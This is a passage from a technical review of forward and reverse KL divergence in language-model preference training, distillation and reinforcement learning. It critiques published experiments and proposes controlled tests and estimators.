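The most serious result came from training models to refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from the model and labelled refusals as better. For over 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO had to lower the probability of one refusal relative to the other. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop.

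*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that on-policy rejected responses reduce squeezing because they are more likely under the model. The refusal experiment shows that using on-policy responses is not always enough. Both answers came from the model before DPO began, but they were so similar that lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other.

Later papers disagree about how much the downward push contributes to learning. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to negative gradients that amplify errors in directions where the loss curves steeply, and reduces it with an optimizer that avoids steeply curved regions. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that upward pushes drive DPO's early progress, while downward pushes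 initially work against it and later shape behaviour outside the training distribution. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that negative gradients always speed up learning.

### Early differences in distillation

The two KL directions are easier to compare in distillation because the teacher supplies the target's probabilities for each next token. In Wu and colleagues' toy experiments, students with the same starting distribution matched the teacher under both forward and reverse KL after 200 to 250 epochs. Early in training, forward KL fitted the teacher's most likely tokens better, and reverse KL fitted the unlikely ones better.

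Wu and colleagues conclude that mode-seeking and mean-seeking do not occur in language-model distillation, because these behaviours require continuous distributions and a student with a single peak. However, their toy students could match the teacher exactly. Shi and colleagues' three-response examples of limited policies show that discrete distributions can produce the same behaviours. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that real students often lack the capacity and training time needed for the two objectives to be equivalent.

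Early in training, the reverse KL is good at removing excess probability from tail tokens, to which the teacher assigns low probability. But the factor p_j makes it slow to raise the probability of a rare token that the student has missed.

Wu and colleagues compared the losses on language models after 10 or 20 epochs, far fewer than in the toy runs. They scored answers with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with reference answers. The table gives results on Dolly and S-NI, two sets of instructions. Their own loss, AKL, gives more weight to the forward KL when the student's errors are mainly on likely tokens and to the reverse KL when they are mainly on unlikely ones.

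| Teacher and student | Test set | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Equal mixture | AKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion to 120 million parameters | Dolly | 23.46 | 22.62 | 23.36 | 23.88 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion to 120 million parameters | S-NI | 16.63 | 17.88 | 17.83 | 19.15 |
| LLaMA, 6.7 billion to 1.1 billion parameters | Dolly | 22.24 | 23.95 | 24.08 | 24.40 |
| LLaMA, 6.7 billion to 1.1 billion parameters | S-NI | 28.07 | 28.90 | 30.98 | 31.37 |

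Neither direction is best in every case, and combining them often works better than using either alone. This fits the idea that they correct different errors early in training, but the students were also much smaller than their teachers, so limited capacity could have contributed.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds a clearer advantage for the forward KL when distilling a 1.82-billion-parameter model into one with 546 million. The student's cross-entropy on the data was 2.42 with the forward KL and 2.70 with the reverse KL. But cross-entropy differs from a forward KL only by a constant, so it favours a student trained with the forward KL.

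Zucchet and Linderman examined how the difference develops over training by having a small student model learn a teacher's next-token distributions for up to thousands of contexts with shared weights, using losses ranging gradually from forward to reverse KL. Early in training, the student's entropy fell smoothly as the loss moved toward reverse KL, but at convergence it dropped abruptly at a certain mixture of the two. When the number of contexts was small enough for the student to match the teacher, the converged entropy was almost the same under every loss.

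Tajwar and colleagues group the reverse KL and on-policy sampling together as mode-seeking, but their effects can be separated. In language models distilled from a larger teacher, the lower entropy of on-policy distillation came from using the reverse KL at each token, not from training on the student's own text.

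## Testing a label on a language model

An experiment supports a mode-seeking or mass-covering label only if its runs differ in the divergence and nothing else. Most experiments cited as evidence also change the target, the data or the sampler (the model that generates the training responses).

### Film reviews with a known reward

Ji and colleagues first tested EXO, their reverse-KL method, on GPT-2 large. The model had to continue the opening of an IMDB film review in a positive tone, and the true reward was a sentiment classifier's log-odds that the review was positive. They plotted the average reward of each checkpoint against its KL from the reference policy, using four completions for each of 512 test openings. A method's *frontier* is the upper edge of this plot, the most reward it achieves at each KL.

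EXO had the better frontier, both with preference pairs and with groups of K responses scored by a reward model. The generalized DPO loss did better than ordinary DPO at K = 4, but its frontier got worse at K = 8, while EXO's began to settle. Ji and colleagues attribute the decline to mean-seeking, since that loss approaches a forward KL as K grows.

At a fixed K, the two group losses use the same responses, soft labels and β, and the same target minimizes both, so they differ only in the direction of the divergence. Raising K from 4 to 8 also changes the data, because each prompt then contributes twice as many responses.

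The reward-KL frontier favours methods that minimise reverse KL. The RLHF objective equals a constant minus β KL(π || π*), so at the same KL from the reference model, a checkpoint with more reward is closer to the target in reverse KL, whatever the value of β. No forward-KL fit can beat the best reverse-KL fit on this measure, even if it keeps many more of the target's good responses. The mass-covering label also predicts that DPO will come closer to the target in forward KL, which the frontier doesn't measure.

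The losses also extract different information from a group at the start of training. Suppose four responses have rewards of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. With β_r = 0.1, as in this experiment, the best response gets over 99.99% of the reward shares, while the policy's shares all start at one quarter. The one-step formulas from the previous section give these pushes on the four scores:

| Reward | Forward KL (generalized DPO) | Reverse KL (EXO) |
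|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −2.19 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.94 |
| 1 | −0.25 | +0.31 |
| 2 | +0.75 | +2.81 |

The forward KL distinguishes only the winner from the three losers, while the reverse KL pushes each response in proportion to how far its reward is from the group's average. The gradients also differ in overall size, but the optimizer, Adam, largely cancels that difference. A model trained with EXO therefore learns more about the ranking from each group at first, which could improve EXO's frontier even when the model can represent the target.

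Ji and colleagues did not vary the model's capacity, so the decline at K = 8 is not specific evidence of misspecification. The target was also extremely narrow, because β_π and the other factor of β were both 0.1, making β 0.01. At that value even a small reward lead gives enormous odds, so the target may have had few separate modes to lose.

Their other evidence is a set of density plots. For randomly chosen openings, they sampled 256 completions from the reference policy, ordered them by probability, and estimated how the target, EXO and DPO reweighted them. EXO matched the target well among the likely completions, and DPO put too much probability on the unlikely ones.

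This looks like mass-covering, but the plotted models were trained on preference pairs, where EXO and DPO have different optima. All the completions came from the reference policy, so the plots leave out any response that only a trained model would write. Longer completions are usually less probable, so the tail that DPO overestimates may consist largely of longer reviews.

### Summaries and dialogue

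Ji and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B on human preferences for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and helpful dialogue. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the supervised model that training started from. The table shows how often the trained model won.

| Method | Training signal | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | 57.0% | 58.0% |
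| EXO | Preference pairs | 83.0% | 73.0% |
| Generalized DPO | Reward model, groups of four | 70.0% | 75.5% |
| PPO | Reward model, own samples | 77.0% | 66.5% |
| EXO | Reward model, groups of four | 88.5% | 83.5% |

The first two rows show a large advantage for EXO, but with preference pairs EXO and DPO have different optima because EXO smooths its labels. When a pair has only one label, EXO's optimal implicit reward gap is about 6.9, while DPO has no finite optimum.

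When labellers disagree, EXO's optimal gap is larger than DPO's. For a pair with a 73% preference, the gaps are about 3.2 and 1. At β = 0.5, the value used in these runs, DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of the better response by 7.4 and EXO's by about 590. EXO may have won more comparisons simply because its optimum favours high rewards more strongly. Smoothing DPO's labels in the same way would equalize the optima for pairs with one label, but DPO's optimal gap for the 73% pair would still be about 1.

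Using a reward model removes the problem, because generalized DPO and EXO then share their soft labels as well as their responses and β. EXO's lead on summaries, 88.5% to 70.0%, is about three times its standard error and is the best evidence in the paper that the direction of the divergence matters in practice. The result doesn't show why it matters, since limited capacity, only four responses per prompt, or a single pass through the data could each have produced the lead. The lead on dialogue is less certain, because GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts and the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points.

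PPO does not fit the pattern. It minimizes a reverse KL to its target, yet it won fewer dialogue comparisons than generalized DPO. Its target differed from that of the group methods, because PPO used a default β of 0.1 and they used 0.05.

Ji and colleagues also varied how EXO splits β between β_r and β_π on the dialogue task, keeping the product at 0.05. The split changes neither the direction of the KL divergence nor the ideal optimum, but the win rate ranged from 76.5% to 83.5%. That 7-point range is almost as large as EXO's 8-point lead over generalized DPO, so if the variation between splits is noise, as it may be, the lead may be noise too. The lowest win rate came from β_π = 1, the setting in which EXO most directly approximates KL(π || π*).

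### H-DPO sharpens the target

Omura and colleagues present H-DPO as a way to make DPO more mode-seeking. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with three random seeds per setting and tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and instruction following (IFEval).

| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 |
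| DPO, β = 0.009 | 25.1 | 26.4 | 31.9 | 59.5 |
| H-DPO, α = 0.95, β = 0.01 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 |
| H-DPO, α = 0.9, β = 0.01 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 |
| H-DPO, α = 0.8, β = 0.01 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 |

The gains are small, and on GSM8K they are within the noise. The second row, DPO at β = 0.009, is a control. H-DPO with α = 0.9 divides the reward by αβ, which is also 0.009, so the two differ only in the power to which the reference policy is raised. The control scored no better overall than ordinary DPO, so any real gain from α = 0.9 seems to come from sharpening the reference policy, which changes the target rather than how the loss fits it.

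H-DPO's target is DPO's target with every probability raised to the power 1/α and rescaled. This keeps the responses in the same order, so both targets would give the same answers if decoding always found the most probable response. But the scores in the table come from temperatures of 0 or 0.1, at which the model takes the most likely token at nearly every step, and choosing tokens this way can produce different responses under the two targets.

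For example, suppose one first token leads to a single answer with probability 0.45 and another leads to two answers with probability 0.275 each. Under DPO's target, the second token is more likely, at 55%. Setting α = 0.5 squares each answer's probability, which makes the first token more likely, at 57%. The benchmark gains may therefore come from the sharper target's effect on token-by-token decoding, so they are not evidence that the model fits a mode of the original target more closely.

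### Forward and reverse KL in reinforcement learning

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 compare the two directions in reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Most change a regularizer, which also changes the target.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues report that models trained with a reverse-KL penalty, or with none, could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Their method, DPH-RL, beat GRPO both on single attempts and on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. It first samples several answers to each prompt from the reference policy. If nearly all are correct, training on that prompt ignores the reward and minimizes KL(π_ref || π), using one stored correct answer. On harder prompts, it maximizes the reward without a KL penalty.

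DPH-RL changes the direction of GRPO's usual KL penalty, the prompts it applies to and the source of the responses. Its forward-KL part amounts to supervised training on the model's own earlier correct answers, which could prevent forgetting even if the mass-covering property of forward KL played no part. To isolate the effect of direction, a control run would have to apply a reverse KL to the same easy prompts and leave the hard ones unpenalized.

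*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment that changes only the direction of a KL penalty. The paper's method, Lp-Reg, protects unlikely but useful tokens such as "wait", which often begin a new line of reasoning. It copies the current policy's next-token distribution, removes the least likely tokens as noise, and rescales the rest. It then penalizes the KL from this filtered copy to the policy, but only where the sampled token was unlikely, survived the filter, and belonged to an answer with a below-average reward. On Qwen3-14B-Base, this forward KL worked much better than the reverse KL.

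The two penalties differ in more than whether they cover or drop modes. If the filter removes 1% of the probability, the forward KL is about 0.01. The exact reverse KL is infinite, because the policy still gives probability to tokens that have zero probability in the filtered copy, so any usable version has to approximate it. The copy also changes with the policy. The result is therefore weak evidence of how either divergence fits a fixed target.

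Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, kept the reverse-KL penalty and varied β. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to its best checkpoint, made that checkpoint the reference policy, and trained for 100 more steps with β between 0.001 and 1. A larger β sharply reduced KL(π || π_ref) but had much less effect on KL(π_ref || π), which they interpret as mode-seeking.

However, KL(π_ref || π) also grows when a policy stops giving bad answers. The exact targets in the running example always keep A four times as likely as B, so they lose no good answer:

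| β | KL(π* \|\| π_ref) | KL(π_ref \|\| π*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 4.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 49.3 |

A high value in the last column comes entirely from the bad answers, C and D. The table does not explain the trend that Huang, Wu and colleagues found, because raising β in the example shrinks the last column faster than the middle one, and they saw the opposite. Their policies may have been far from their targets after 100 steps. Counting correct and incorrect answers separately would show which had disappeared.

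The same penalty can also have different effects depending on where it enters the algorithm. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that GRPO's penalty treats each token separately. An early token influences what the model writes next, and therefore the later penalties, but the usual update ignores this. When they added the later penalties to the early token's update, the model kept a higher entropy, stayed closer to the reference policy, and in their main large-model experiment solved more problems within 16 attempts. Both versions used reverse KL, so the label cannot predict the difference.

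Yao and colleagues also show that GRPO does not maximize average reward, because it divides each reward's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. With right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, the update then follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the accuracy. The slope of this function, 1/√(p(1 − p)), grows without limit as p approaches 1. In the running example at β = 0.5, it exceeds the slope of the KL penalty at every accuracy above 50%, so the ideal optimum is (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) rather than π*. Comparing GRPO with a forward-KL fit at the same β therefore means comparing methods with different targets.

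*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a target that changes each round. Its objective penalizes distance from both the initial model π_0 and the current model π_t, with weights α and 1 − α. The target is proportional to π_0^α π_t^(1−α) exp(A/β), where A is the reward minus the current model's average reward. If the rounds converge, π_t equals its own target, which is then π_0 exp(r/(αβ)) up to normalization, the usual target with β reduced to αβ.

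Their main method fits each round's target by weighted likelihood, which is forward-KL fitting, and they report that it outperforms standard RLHF. But a version of PPO with the same two penalties also won 58.5% of comparisons against ordinary PPO. Both versions of PPO use reverse-KL penalties, so a change of direction can't explain that gain. He and colleagues also call KL(π || π_0) a forward KL, so readers who rely on their wording would get the penalty's direction wrong.

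The sampler can matter as much as any of these changes. In Huang, Xu and colleagues' experiments, GRPO averaged 57.4% on five mathematics benchmarks when it trained Qwen3-14B-Base on fresh responses, and 51.1% when it reused each batch for eight updates. On Qwen2.5-32B the figures were 48.6% and 47.3%. The 6.3-point gap on the 14-billion-parameter model is more than twice Lp-Reg's lead over the next-best method on that model. If a reverse-KL run trains on the model's own responses while a forward-KL run trains on a fixed dataset, the sampler alone could produce a difference this large.

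### A test that changes only the divergence

A better test keeps the target fixed and also controls the data and the sampler. The researcher first uses the formula for π* to check that it gives substantial probability to at least two good modes, since a policy cannot drop modes that the target barely contains. Restricting the test to short answers from a limited set makes π* easy to compute exactly. If the reference policy strongly prefers one good answer, a reward bonus like MARA's can balance the target.

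A researcher can compare the two directions using the two group losses from the EXO experiments, which approximate the forward and reverse KL to the same target when β_π = 1, β_r = β and the groups of responses from π_ref are large. Both runs should use the same prompts, responses, soft labels and starting weights, and the researcher should repeat them with several random seeds. Each loss needs its own learning rate because the gradients can differ greatly in size.

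If training works, the forward-KL run should have the lower KL(π* || π), and the reverse-KL run should have the lower KL(π || π*). If one run has the higher value of both divergences, it has not reached its optimum, and it would be too early to compare modes.

The next step is to vary capacity, sample size and training steps one at a time to see which narrows the gap between the two runs.

| Change | What a shrinking gap suggests |
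|---|---|
| Train more of the model's parameters, or use a larger model | The smaller model could not represent the target |
| Use more prompts and more responses per prompt | The runs had filled in missing data differently |
| Train for more steps | The runs were taking different paths to the same optimum |

The first row is the situation the labels originally described. It is the hardest to isolate because larger models often learn faster and generalize better. Shi and colleagues' frozen blocks, for example, changed both capacity and the course of training. A capacity test therefore needs plenty of data and long runs at every model size. If none of the three changes narrows the gap, the objectives may have different targets, perhaps because of label smoothing or reward normalization.

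With soft labels and a flexible enough model, both losses are lowest when the policy matches the reward shares in every training group. When data is limited, any difference between the runs at convergence should therefore appear in responses outside those groups, so it helps to measure the difference separately on responses from the training groups and on new ones.

Researchers can check for convergence by swapping the losses. They continue training the final forward-KL model with the reverse KL, and the final reverse-KL model with the forward KL. If neither model moves, each is at a minimum of both losses. If each model moves to where the other's original training ended, the two losses have different optima, as expected under misspecification. If the swapped runs end somewhere new, the starting point or the length of training still affects the result.

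### Estimating the divergences

The policy's own samples are enough to estimate the reverse KL:

KL(π || π*) = average, over y from π, of [ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β ] + log Z(x).

The forward KL needs samples from the target:

KL(π* || π) = average, over y from π*, of [ log(π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)) + r(x,y)/β ] − log Z(x).

When we compare two policies on the same prompts, log Z(x) cancels, so we don't have to estimate it.

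If the highest possible reward, r_max, is known, rejection sampling gives exact samples from the target. The researcher draws responses from π_ref and keeps each one with probability exp((r − r_max)/β). In the running example at β = 0.5, this keeps every A and B and 13.5% of the Cs and Ds.

Weighting the responses by exp(r/β) also works, but very few of them may carry most of the weight. Suppose one response in 1,000 is correct and β is 0.1. Then 10,000 weighted samples are equivalent to only about 11 independent samples from the target. Researchers should report this effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.

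The choice of estimator for KL(π || π_ref) also matters, and Yao and colleagues describe two common ones. With a = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), k1 averages log a, and k3 averages 1/a + log a − 1. Both are correct on average over the policy's own samples, and k3 is popular because it is never negative.

However, k3 can underestimate the KL when a policy has collapsed. Suppose training has left A with nearly all the probability and the other three responses with one chance in a billion each. A few thousand samples would all be A, with a = 1/0.4. k1 would give 0.916, the correct KL, but k3 would give only 0.316. The average of 1/a should be 1, but here it is 0.4 because the samples include none of the responses that make up the other 60% of the reference policy. An average well below 1 is therefore a useful warning that the policy has nearly stopped producing some of the reference policy's responses.

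Neither divergence shows which responses are missing, so researchers should also estimate the probability of known modes. They can define the modes before training, for instance as different solution methods, and then count how often each one appears in samples. If a mode has 10% of the target's probability, 50 samples from the target have only a 0.5% chance of missing it. For rarer modes, researchers can compare the log-probabilities of specific responses instead. They should total good and bad modes separately, since π* is supposed to make the bad ones rare.

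### Decoding and benchmark scores

All these measurements require sampling at temperature 1, or at whatever temperature defined the policy during training. Ji and colleagues, for example, used a temperature of 0.8 for both training and testing in every task except instruction following. Lower temperatures can make a policy look mode-seeking when it isn't. If A and B differ in a single token and A is four times as likely, the odds become about 10 to 1 at a temperature of 0.6 and about a million to 1 at 0.1. Keeping only the most likely tokens at each step has a similar effect.

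Comparing models at a single temperature can also mislead a developer who wants varied answers. At temperature 1, H-DPO's answers became less varied as α fell. But when Omura and colleagues adjusted the temperature and compared models at equal accuracy on MMLU-Pro, the models with smaller α had higher entropy.

Accuracy can't distinguish the policy (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) from (1, 0, 0, 0), because both are always right.

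Pass@k has the same weakness, although researchers often use it to measure diversity. On a single prompt with independent attempts, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so it depends only on the accuracy p. A policy that always gives the same correct answer has a perfect score. At a fixed average accuracy, average pass@k falls when accuracy varies more across prompts. For example, a model that is right half the time on each of two problems has an average pass@16 of almost 100%, while a model that is always right on one and always wrong on the other has an average of 50%.

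If correct answers earn the reward, a fall in pass@k on the training prompts means that the policy has moved away from its target on some of those prompts, as a fall in accuracy would. A fall only on new prompts suggests poor generalization. Neither result shows that the policy dropped one correct method in favour of another.
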